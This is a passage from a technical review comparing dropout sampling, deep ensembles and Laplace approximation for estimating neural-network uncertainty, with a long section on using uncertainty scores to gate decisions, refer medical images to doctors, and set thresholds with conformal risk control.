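| Advertising: calibration gap, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, dropout was as well calibrated as the ensemble under typical distortions but clearly worse under strong ones. On ImageNet, it was better calibrated than an ordinary network but had a worse Brier score, so its predictions must have become less informative. Ovadia and colleagues did not tune the settings on ImageNet as they did elsewhere, which may have put dropout at a disadvantage. On the advertising data, dropout had the smallest gaps of the three, and its Brier score was better than the ensemble's once more than 60% of the labels were random.

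Temperature scaling, a much simpler correction, achieves part of dropout's improvement. It divides a trained network's raw scores by one number, fitted on held-out familiar data. Under the CIFAR-10 distortions, it reduced the upper-quartile gap to 0.180, close to dropout's 0.174, with a single pass per image. Its Brier score of 0.392 was worse than dropout's.

Every method, including ensembles, became less reliable as the shift grew. In the genetic test, the researchers trained classifiers on ten types of bacteria and then added sequences from 60 others to the test data. Ensembles did best, but even they were right less than 65% of the time when their confidence was at least 90%.

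All these measures score only the average prediction, so an ensemble could win with a spread no more meaningful than dropout's.

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön examined the uncertainty more directly in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, using driving scenes. They trained networks only on computer-generated images and tested them on real ones. In the first task, the network received a camera image and a few laser distance measurements, and had to fill in the remaining distances. The researchers checked whether pixels with higher total variance also had larger errors, and whether intervals computed from it contained the right share of the true distances.

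Ensembles ranked the errors better than dropout at every number of samples from 2 to 32. Adding networks also improved the calibration of their intervals, while adding passes made dropout's calibration worse. More passes reduce only the sampling error, so the decline suggests that the dropout variance itself was wrong for the real images. Gustafsson and colleagues used a fixed dropout rate of 0.5 and accept that careful tuning might let dropout match ensembles on a particular task.

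In the second task, labelling every pixel of a street scene, both methods improved with more samples. The ensemble went from overconfident to slightly underconfident, but dropout stopped improving while it was still overconfident.

### Where to put the dropout layers

Dropout may do worse partly because it is poorly placed in the network. Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, tested four placements on cropped images of traffic: throughout the network, only before the output, only after the layers that extract features, or throughout the layers that follow them. They compared these with ensembles of five networks, using three network designs. The test images included real snow, simulated rain and fog, unusual vehicles, and objects outside the training classes.

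They conclude that well-placed dropout layers can approximate an ensemble efficiently, but the right place varied. A single dropout layer after the feature extractor worked well for naming an object but poorly for locating it. For rain, which disturbs fine detail, dropout worked best among the layers that extract features, while for fog and unusual objects it worked best near the output. A user would therefore have to know what kind of shift to expect in order to place the dropout layers, a choice that ensembles don't require.

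Applying dropout only before the last layer saves computation, because the network can compute everything up to that layer once and repeat only the final step. If the last layer accounts for 1% of the computation, a hundred passes take about as long as two full ones. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, though, this shortcut lost dropout's calibration benefit. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, the median calibration gap was 0.136 with the shortcut, 0.127 for an ordinary network and 0.034 with dropout throughout.

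### A side-by-side test from 2026

In *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026) ran all three methods on the same tasks with the same network designs. They used five dropout passes, ensembles of five networks, and the Laplace method from *Laplace Redux*. They were promoting their own method, which switches randomly between activation functions, so they had no obvious reason to favour any of the three.

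In the table, lower calibration gaps are better. The detection score is the percentage of pairs in which an image from another data set gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar image, so 50 is no better than chance. The last four rows are for segmentation tasks, in which the network labels each pixel.

| Data | Gap: dropout | Gap: ensemble | Gap: Laplace | Detection: dropout | Detection: ensemble | Detection: Laplace |
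|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.090 | 84.2 | 91.9 | 92.6 |
| MiniImageNet | 0.067 | 0.039 | 0.052 | 81.6 | 84.1 | 80.4 |
| BloodMNIST | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 93.8 | 99.1 | 94.2 |
| PathMNIST | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.045 | 89.4 | 86.0 | 44.7 |
| Aerial roads | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 53.1 | 57.3 | 52.8 |
| Retinal vessels | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.086 | 82.2 | 89.6 | 86.5 |
| Brain tissue | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 87.3 | 85.7 | 88.7 |
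| Liver scans | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.003 | – | – | – |

The ensemble was better calibrated than dropout on seven of the eight data sets and better at detecting unfamiliar images on five of seven. Some of the margins are tiny, and Sarhangzadeh and colleagues report the variation between runs only for their own method. On the aerial images, no method was much better than chance.

Laplace performed inconsistently across datasets. It had the best detection score on CIFAR-10 and on brain tissue, but on PathMNIST it gave familiar images higher uncertainty than unfamiliar ones more often than not. On BloodMNIST its accuracy was 80%, while every other method reached 98%. Laplace begins with an ordinary trained network, so the drop suggests a failed fit or a mistake in the table rather than a general property of the method. A badly chosen prior width could also produce large calibration gaps, since the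 prior alone determines the variance in directions that the data do not constrain. These results show that Laplace needs checking on each task, but they are weak evidence about how well a carefully tuned version would do.

### Joint predictions

Benchmarks usually score one prediction at a time, which can hide the difference between ignorance and noise. The unknown coin from the first section lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. For a single toss, the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 for both this coin and a fair one. But the probability of ten heads in ten tosses is ½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 0.17, for the unknown coin and about 0.001 for the fair one.

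A forecast for several outcomes together is a joint prediction. A neural network's joint prediction for inputs x₁ to x_k averages a product over weight settings:

p(y₁, …, y_k) = average over w of p(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × p(y_k | x_k, w)

An ensemble uses one network for every factor in the product and then averages over the networks. With dropout, the user has to apply the same mask to all *k* inputs in a pass. Drawing a new mask for each input would make the errors look independent, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge would appear in the forecast as random noise.

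Separating ignorance from noise matters for decisions that depend on several predictions at once. A company that buys fifty machines based on one model's forecast needs to know whether the errors are likely to cancel out or go the same way. The Neural Testbed, a benchmark by Osband and colleagues (2021), scores joint predictions against an artificial data source whose true probabilities are known. Some popular methods did well on single predictions but badly on joint ones, and the joint score better predicted performance in decision tasks. A good calibration score on single images therefore doesn't show that a method has separated ignorance from noise.

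### Whether an ensemble adds more than a larger network

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, question whether the disagreement in an ensemble tells users much that a single network could not. They measure a classifier's uncertainty as one minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

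ensemble uncertainty = disagreement + average uncertainty of the single networks

If two networks give class 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their individual uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The mean prediction of 0.7 has an uncertainty of 0.42, so the networks' disagreement is the difference, 0.08.

Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and tested them on familiar and shifted images. As expected, the networks disagreed more on shifted images. But among images on which the single networks were equally uncertain, disagreement differed by at most a few percentage points between familiar and shifted images. Disagreement rose under shift because each network's own uncertainty rose, and that increase can be measured with a single network.

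This is a problem for interpreting disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. If disagreement measured missing knowledge separately from noise, it should be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones with the same apparent noise. Abe and colleagues show that exact Bayesian inference behaves this way in a simpler setting. They conclude that ensemble members are not true posterior samples, but take no position on whether ensembles should be called approximate Bayesian averaging.

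In one comparison, an ensemble of four small networks had the same Brier score as one wider network, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of it. The ensemble and the wider network also tended to improve on the same images. Their gains over one small network had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new version. Across a wide range of models, an ensemble was as accurate on shifted data as would be expected of a single network with the same accuracy on familiar data. The same held for dropout sampling.

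Ovadia and colleagues had found, seemingly in conflict with this, that doubling the width of their CIFAR-10 networks did not improve calibration or accuracy under medium and strong shifts, with or without dropout. The two results are compatible if simply widening a network often fails to produce one that matches an ensemble. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that such a network can be hard to train and still regard ensembles as a dependable way to improve predictions.

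Their result concerns classifiers, where each network's class probabilities already give some measure of uncertainty. A network that predicts a number may have no comparable measure. If it learns a noise variance, that variance reflects the scatter in the training data and need not rise where there is no data, so disagreement between networks can still be the only sign of uncertainty there.

### The size of an ensemble's spread

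The one-weight example showed that an ensemble's spread can be zero when the true uncertainty is not. Large models may come close to this in practice. Andreas Kirsch (2025), whom Gillis and Trappenberg cite, found that the epistemic uncertainty of large models can collapse because supposedly independent parts share weights and act like far fewer models. The usual training has no step to set the spread to the right size.

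Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, correct the size afterwards. They build intervals of the form

prediction ± (γ₁ × noise estimate + γ₂ × ensemble spread)

and choose the two factors on held-out data. With deep ensembles on 17 regression data sets, this made 95% intervals 29% narrower on average than the ensemble's own, and the advantage remained when they also calibrated the ensemble's intervals. Multiplying all the intervals by one number was therefore not enough. The spread needed a separate estimate of noise beside it, with its own scale.

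In an example on house prices, the fitted settings imply that the ensemble spread should be multiplied by about 0.6 when the models saw two features of each house and by about 1.9 when they saw all 80. So the spread was sometimes too large, but never less than about half the size it should have been. However, Azizi and colleagues refitted each model on resampled data, which ordinary deep ensembles don't do. Resampling adds variation that comes directly from the limited number of examples.

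### Language models with adapters

Training several large language models to form an ensemble is rarely affordable. Fine-tuning with adapters, small sets of new weights trained on top of a frozen model, is cheaper. LoRA, the common low-rank design, adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, it trains 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million.

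All three methods become practical when only a small adapter is trained and the rest of the model is frozen. An ensemble needs several adapters but only one copy of the frozen model. Dropout can act on the adapter even if the original training did not use it. The Laplace approximation needs a curvature matrix for only the adapter's weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang et al., 2024) applied this approximation after ordinary fine-tuning and found that it considerably improved calibration, which tends to suffer when there is little fine-tuning data.

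The adapter also limits what any of these scores can detect. If the frozen model contributes 10 to a raw score and the adapter contributes 0.5, masking the adapter's units can change only the 0.5. Retraining the adapter from a new seed changes little more. An error that the frozen model learned from its original training text would appear in every dropout pass and every ensemble member. The spread therefore measures uncertainty about the fine-tuning. It can help show whether there were enough fine-tuning examples, but it is a poor guide to how reliable the model is on the subject.

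### Costs and known failures

With the same number of samples, dropout and ensembles take equally long to produce a prediction, but an ensemble of five networks needs five times as much training and storage. The ensemble can still need less computation overall if dropout uses more samples. Suppose a classifier trains on 50,000 images for 200 rounds, and each training step on one image takes as much computation as three predictions. Training four extra networks then takes as much computation as 120 million predictions. If the alternative is fifty dropout passes per input, the ensemble uses 45 fewer passes per input and makes up for the extra training after about 2.7 million inputs. For a system that must answer quickly, the delay may be a stronger reason to avoid fifty passes, unless it can run them in parallel.

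Of the three methods, Laplace takes the least compute to run, at least in its last-layer version, and it works on networks trained without dropout. It is therefore easy to add to a comparison, even where its results are poor.

| | Dropout sampling | Deep ensemble | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | One training, with dropout | One training per network, usually five | One ordinary training plus the curvature calculation |
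| Cost per prediction | One full pass per mask, often 5 to 100 | One full pass per network | About one pass for the last-layer version, more for the full network or for sampling |
| Response to more data | No guaranteed fall at a fixed rate, though it often falls in large networks | Usually falls, but can level off | Falls roughly as 1/*n* in directions the data determine, and stays at the prior's value in the others |
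| Response to distribution shift | Usually better calibrated than an ordinary network, and usually behind ensembles when the shift is strong | Best in most tests, but still overconfident under strong shift | Varies widely between tasks |
| Main known failure | Low variance in gaps, and a scale that depends on the dropout rate | No warning when all the networks make the same error | Covers one solution only, and the last-layer version ignores doubt about the features |

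## Using dropout variance to decide when a system may act

A gate is a rule that lets a system use a model's output only if the output's uncertainty score is below a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a person or a fallback. The faults of dropout variance matter more here than when choosing images to label, because the system acts on wrong outputs that have low scores. Gates based on dropout scores have been useful on familiar data. Under distribution shift, their results have ranged from excellent to barely better than deferring cases at random, and users can't tell from the score alone which to expect.

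### How to score a gate

A gate is usually judged by its coverage, the share of cases it accepts, and by the error rate among those cases. A stricter threshold usually lowers both. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends averaging the error rate over all thresholds, which gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. Suppose a classifier gets one of four cases wrong. If the wrong case has the highest uncertainty, the error rates when accepting one, two, three and four cases are 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.06. If the wrong case has the lowest uncertainty, the error rates are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, which average 0.52.

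Many papers instead report how often a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer. Jaeger and colleagues object that this measure ignores how a method changes the classifier. Training with dropout changes which cases the network gets wrong, and a method that added many easily detected errors would score better. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a method called ConfidNet separated errors from correct answers better than a dropout score did, but dropout had the better AURC because its network made fewer errors.

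Other papers test whether the score is higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. This is useful for finding unfamiliar inputs, but a gate has to stop errors from any source, and a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

### An example with an unseen group

Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. Two hundred of the 10,000 cases come from a group missing from the training data, such as patients scanned with a new camera, and the model gets half of them wrong. The group's uncertainty scores look like those of ordinary cases. The gate defers the 1,000 cases with the highest scores.

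| | Ordinary cases | Unseen group | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Errors | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Cases deferred | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Errors deferred | 280 | 10 | 290 |
| Errors among accepted cases | 120 of 8,820 (1.4%) | 90 of 180 (50%) | 210 of 9,000 (2.3%) |

The gate cuts the overall error rate from 5% to 2.3% by deferring a tenth of the cases. It does not lower the error rate for the unseen group, where 90 of the 100 errors remain and half of the accepted answers are still wrong. The overall rate does not reveal this because the group is small. If the group grew to 10% of all cases and the gate still deferred a tenth of each group, the error rate among accepted cases would be 6.2%, higher than the original 5% without the gate.

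The benefit also depends on what happens to the deferred cases. If the people who review them get 10% wrong, they add 100 errors to the 210 the system made in the cases it was allowed to decide.

### What a threshold needs from the score

Every gate needs errors to have higher uncertainty scores than correct answers most of the time. This is enough if the system can wait for a full batch and defer the tenth of cases with the highest scores. A system that must decide on each case as it arrives needs a fixed threshold, so the scale of the scores matters too. If users keep that threshold after retraining, the scale must also stay the same. The score must also be high for kinds of input the model was not trained on, unless the model handles them well.

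Dropout variance can fail each of these requirements. In the one-layer network described earlier, with 500 units and a dropout rate of 0.2, a variance threshold of 0.1 accepts every prediction below about 14. It therefore accepts a prediction of 10 (variance 0.05) and defers one of 20 (variance 0.20), even if both rest on the same amount of evidence. The cut-off also changes with settings that don't measure how much the network has learned. Retraining the network with 5,000 units raises it to about 45, while keeping 500 units and raising the dropout rate to 0.5 lowers it to about 7.

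A gate that lets a system act when dropout variance is low can let it act in gaps between the training data. With one hidden layer of ReLU units and no dropout on the inputs, a gate that accepts the inputs at both ends of a gap must accept every input on the line between them.

Some decisions depend on whether the true value is above or below a limit. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, describe a clinician who starts treatment if a measurement exceeds a limit. The quantity to threshold is then the probability that the true value is on the other side of the limit from the prediction, rather than the variance, even if the variance is accurate. Suppose the limit for systolic blood pressure is 140, and a gate accepts predictions with a standard deviation below 4. It defers a patient with a prediction of 160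 and a standard deviation of 5, who is almost certainly above the limit. It accepts a patient with a prediction of 142 and a standard deviation of 3, who has about a 25% chance of being below the limit.

A gate based on that probability would handle both patients correctly only if the uncertainty has the right scale. Harris and colleagues describe an error bar that is supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time but does so only 80% of the time. If the error bar is symmetric and its lower end just touches the limit, the clinician thinks the risk of unnecessary treatment is 2.5% when it is actually 10%.

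### Decisions that change with the masks

Even if the threshold is right, the gate uses only an estimate of the dropout variance. The table shows how the sampling error described in the first section affects a gate with a threshold of 0.1 when outputs are roughly Gaussian.

| Passes | Typical relative error | Chance of accepting an input with true variance 0.20 | Chance of deferring an input with true variance 0.05 |
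|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 26% | 9% |
| 20 | 32% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 20% | 0.1% | Below 0.01% |

With five passes, a gate accepts about a quarter of the inputs whose variance is 0.20, twice the threshold. If the system retries deferred inputs with fresh masks, up to three attempts in all, the chance of accepting such an input rises to 60%. Using the same masks every time makes the decisions repeatable but no more accurate, because the sampling error is then the same on every attempt.

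### Referring patients to a doctor

The best-known tests of this use of dropout concern diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the retina and scored the uncertainty of each image by the standard deviation of its predicted probability of disease across dropout passes. When they referred the most uncertain 20% of 53,576 test images, accuracy on the rest rose from about 87% to 90%. The referred fifth therefore contained nearly two-fifths of the errors, about twice as many as a random fifth would.

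The improvement also appeared with a second network, with a stricter definition of disease, and on 1,200 images from a separate collection, Messidor. The score tended to pick out cases that were ambiguous for doctors too. At one threshold, nearly 20% of the referred images came from patients whose two eyes had different diagnoses, compared with about 8% of the accepted images. Uncertainty from a single ordinary pass did worse than dropout. For mild disease, it did worse than random referral until the share of referred images reached about 30%.

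These results support using dropout to find difficult retinal images, but not to recognise images of the wrong kind. Leibig and colleagues also ran the networks on 49,101 everyday photographs, which a retinal classifier should always reject. Their uncertainty scores overlapped heavily with those of real retinal images, because the networks were uncertain about many real images too. A separate network that learned to compress and reconstruct the features of familiar images did much better. Its reconstruction errors were clearly higher for the everyday photographs.

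Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, tested harder shifts. In one test, they trained networks on images from the United States and applied them to 2,929 images from India, taken with different equipment. In another, they trained on patients with at most moderate disease and tested on severe cases. They used five dropout passes per image and ensembles of three networks. Their score was predictive entropy, so their gates used total uncertainty rather than dropout variance alone. The last column below is calculated from the average accuracies. Random referral would give 50% in every row.

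| Test images | Method | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy after referring half | Share of errors referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (familiar) | Ordinary network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 82% |
| United States (familiar) | Dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86% |
| United States (familiar) | Ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 86% |
| India | Ordinary network | 86.2% | 87.6% | 55% |
| India | Dropout | 86.8% | 88.1% | 55% |
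| India | Ensemble | 87.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Severe disease | Ordinary network | 74.4% | 93.2% | 87% |
| Severe disease | Dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 98% |
| Severe disease | Ensemble | 74.5% | 89.8% | 80% |

On the severe cases, dropout was by a wide margin the best of the three methods for deciding which patients to refer. On the Indian images, referring half of the patients to a doctor removed little more than half of the errors, which is almost no better than choosing patients at random.

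This did not show in the usual measure of diagnostic quality, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a diseased image gets a higher predicted probability of disease than a healthy one. Without referral, dropout's AUC was higher on the Indian images (94.0%) than on the American ones (91.4%), so a developer could have concluded that the system worked in India. When Band and colleagues referred the most uncertain 70% of the Indian images, the AUC on the rest fell to 65.3%. Part of that fall may come from the changed mix of healthy and diseased images, since accuracy on the same images rose slightly. The share of errors referred is easier to interpret when judging a gate.

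The two shifts also show that testing only whether uncertainty is higher for unfamiliar inputs can mislead. In pairs of one familiar and one shifted image, dropout gave the shifted image the higher uncertainty only 38% of the time for the Indian images and 35% for the severe cases, both worse than chance. This did little harm for severe disease, because advanced disease is usually easier to see and the network's confident diagnoses were mostly correct. An ensemble based on another Bayesian method gave the severe cases higher uncertainty 80% of the time, but it diagnosed only 54% of them correctly, and only 61% of those left after the most uncertain 70% were referred.

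Band and colleagues ranked the images within each test set and referred a chosen share, so their referral figures do not measure the effect of using a fixed threshold. A clinic would more likely set one threshold using familiar images and apply it to all new ones. Because the shifted images tended to have lower scores, a threshold that refers half of the American images would probably refer fewer than half of the Indian ones.

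Band and colleagues partly remedied this problem by using a small labelled sample of Indian images, as well as American ones, to choose their training settings. The networks never trained on the Indian sample, but both their predictions and their referral decisions improved on the Indian test images.

### Comparison with softmax confidence

A dropout gate justifies its extra passes only if it works better than the confidence of an ordinary network, which takes one pass. Jaeger and colleagues compared the two on a wide range of image data, using 50 dropout passes. They tested small convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, which they first trained on a large general image collection. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, so a value of 100 means that 10% of accepted cases are wrong, averaged over all thresholds. "Dropout mean" is the largest class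 probability after averaging over masks.

| Test images | Convolutional: softmax | Convolutional: dropout mean | Convolutional: mutual information | Transformer: softmax | Transformer: dropout mean | Transformer: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, familiar hospitals | 10.1 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Tissue, new hospital | 143 | 151 | 164 | 63 | 304 | 316 |
| CIFAR-10, familiar | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
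| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93 | 81 | 88 | 9.8 | 18.2 | 18.9 |
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 70 | 67 | 77 | 14.2 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| CIFAR-100, new subclasses | 230 | 217 | 221 | 70 | 76 | 76 |

Averaging over masks helped on all the familiar data. On shifted data, it usually helped the convolutional networks but made the transformer worse every time, by a factor of almost five on tissue from a new hospital. AURC combines the classifier's accuracy with the quality of the ranking, so the figures don't show which of the two deteriorated. A user who had tested the transformer only on familiar hospitals would have chosen dropout and got the worse system.

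Mutual information did no better than the plain average in almost every row, even though it is meant to isolate what the network does not know and so should have had an advantage under shift. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that their results do not distinguish between the two types of uncertainty, and that no method they tested beat softmax confidence, with or without averaging over masks, across a realistic range of failures.

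They also found that rounding can distort such comparisons. When a network is very confident, standard 32-bit arithmetic may round its top probability to exactly 1, so many cases tie and can no longer be ranked. For the transformer on familiar CIFAR-10 images, this alone raised the AURC of softmax confidence from 0.95 to 3.48. A comparison that rounded only the ordinary network's output could make dropout look four times better, although the real difference is about 10%.

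These findings qualify the result of Leibig and colleagues, who found that a single ordinary pass did much worse than dropout. Dropout had that advantage with their networks and images, but it does not always have it.

### Driving and game-playing

The driving study by Diet and colleagues shows that one system may need different gates for different outputs. They tested 438 unusual objects from known classes, such as concrete mixers and seated people, using 20 dropout passes. For naming the object, dropout had the worst calibration, with a gap of 0.067, compared with 0.057 for the ordinary network and 0.044 for an ensemble. Dropout also reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 85.4%. For locating the object, dropout's uncertainty was better calibrated than the ensemble's on these images and on every other test set except heavy rain. But a car that used this position uncertainty to decide whether to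 trust the object's label would be relying on a score that measures something else. Calibration is also only indirect evidence of how well a gate would work.

In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) built a system that refers uncertain decisions to a language model instead of a person. An agent crosses a grid representing a frozen lake and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal without falling into a hole. At each step, the system runs the agent's network 100 times at a dropout rate of 0.2. If the total uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the language model receives the agent's suggested move and may replace it.

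On new maps of the same size as in training, help from a language model made almost no difference. On 6 × 6 maps, for example, the agent's average reward was 0.93 with or without the largest language model. But when the researchers trained the agent on 8 × 8 maps and tested it on smaller ones, it almost never reached the goal alone. With help from a language model of 32 billion parameters, its average reward was 0.95 on 4 × 4 maps and 0.58 on 7 × 7 maps.

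This shows that the agent and the language model work well together on those maps, but it is not evidence that the gate works. In each of these transfer tests, the system consulted the language model on 100% of steps, so a rule of always asking would have produced the same moves without the hundred passes. The score may have correctly recognised the maps as unfamiliar, or the threshold may have been too low. Comparing request rates between tests doesn't show which explanation is right, because Monteiro and colleagues chose their thresholds in 22 separate searches.

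Another limitation of their score, the predictive entropy, is that it is also high when several moves are equally good. An agent that knows a map perfectly but is indifferent between two safe moves would trigger a request at some of the thresholds they used.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Someone could accept all these faults and still defend the gate, because statistical methods can choose a threshold that limits errors for any score, whether or not it is Bayesian, well scaled or related to the error. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes one such method, conformal risk control, which keeps the expected loss below a chosen limit. Its only assumption about the data is exchangeability, meaning that the cases used to set the threshold and the cases met in use could be reordered together without changing their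 joint probability.

For a gate, let the loss be 1 if the gate accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The user collects *n* labelled cases that played no part in training, and counts the number *k* that are both accepted and wrong at each threshold. The method then picks the loosest threshold for which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. With 999 cases and a limit of 2%, up to 19 accepted errors are allowed. With fewer than 49 cases, no threshold qualifies and the gate must defer everything.

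The guarantee keeps errors within the user's limit even when the dropout score is useless, but a score that ranks cases poorly leads to more deferrals. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, a gate with random scores can meet the 2% limit only by deferring about 60% of cases. The gate in the earlier example would meet it by deferring slightly more than 10%.

The guarantee limits accepted errors as a share of all cases, not as a share of accepted cases. If a gate accepts 1,000 of 10,000 cases and 100 of those are wrong, the first share is 1% and the second is 10%. The simple rule above doesn't work for the second share, because loosening the threshold can either raise or lower it. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the theory to losses that can move in both directions. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines one threshold for accepting a case with another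 that sets how many possible classes the answer may include, so it can meet targets for both coverage and error.

The limit also applies to the average error over possible calibration sets, so the error at a particular threshold may exceed it. Other methods keep the expected error below the limit with a stated probability, such as 95%. But *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out that all these guarantees hold on average over the distribution of the calibration data. In the earlier example, a gate could meet an overall limit of 2.5% while half of the accepted answers for the unseen group were wrong. If that group became more common, the overall guarantee would fail too.

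One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, which works for groups that the user knows about and has enough labelled cases for. Another is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble those in use. Suppose a group makes up 20 of 1,000 calibration cases but half of the cases in use. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 25, and the other cases get a weight of about 0.5. The weighted sample carries only about as much information as 78 equally weighted cases, because those 20 cases have half the total weight. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* notes that large weights may require larger calibration samples, and that capping them reduces the variability but usually introduces bias.

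Reweighting also requires knowing the weights. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026), for example, assumes they are given when it extends its guarantee to a shifted distribution. Users have to estimate them from data, and errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. If a group is entirely missing from the calibration data, reweighting cannot correct for its absence, so the method cannot protect against errors on the inputs for which people most want an uncertainty score.

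*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes how to keep a guarantee valid from whether the score measures the right kind of uncertainty. The defence of dropout based on guarantees addresses only the first question. It gives a good reason to calibrate any gate on representative data, which doesn't require the Bayesian derivation, but no reason to expect dropout variance to detect unfamiliar inputs.

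### Checks before and during use

The failures above suggest tests that a user can run with labelled data and a modest amount of computation:

1. Compare the dropout gate with softmax confidence from one ordinary pass and with random deferral, at the share of deferrals the user can afford. Use 64-bit precision for the probabilities. For numerical predictions, where there is no softmax, compare it with the network's own noise estimate and with the size of the prediction. If the simpler score stops as many errors, dropout sampling is not worth its extra passes.

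2. Hold out whole groups, such as one hospital, country or type of vehicle. Train without them, set the threshold on the remaining data, and count how many errors from the missing group pass the gate. The test covers only the kinds of shift that the user can imitate, but the failure on the Indian images would have shown up in a test like this.

3. Score the same inputs several times with fresh masks and count how many decisions change. If too many do, use more passes. Don't let the system retry a deferred case until it passes.

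4. Set the threshold again after every retraining and after any change to the dropout rate, the width of the network or the units of the output. For numerical predictions, also check that the score still finds errors among predictions of similar size. If it doesn't, the gate may only be deferring large numbers.

5. Add a separate check for inputs of the wrong kind, such as the reconstruction error that Leibig and colleagues used. Test it on examples that the system should reject outright.

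A gate that passes these tests can still fail later, when the cases change. A person reviews the cases it defers and finds the errors among them, but normally nobody reviews the cases it accepts. If accepted errors increase while the number of deferred cases stays steady, users who look only at deferred cases could miss the change.

The solution is to label a random sample of accepted cases as well. In the earlier example, a sample of 300 would contain about seven errors, for an estimated error rate of 2.3%. The true rate could plausibly be above 4%, so a small sample can detect only large failures. About three of the seven errors would come from the unseen group, which supplies only about six of the 300 cases. Someone who checked the source of each error might therefore discover the new camera long before the overall error rate was high enough to cause concern.

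If users check the results every week against an ordinary 95% confidence limit, the chance of at least one false reassurance grows with each check. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error rate among accepted cases that stays valid however often users check. The bound requires randomly sampled labels from each period and a minimum share of accepted cases. If it rises above the maximum the user has set, the safe response is to defer every case until someone has found the cause and recalibrated the gate.
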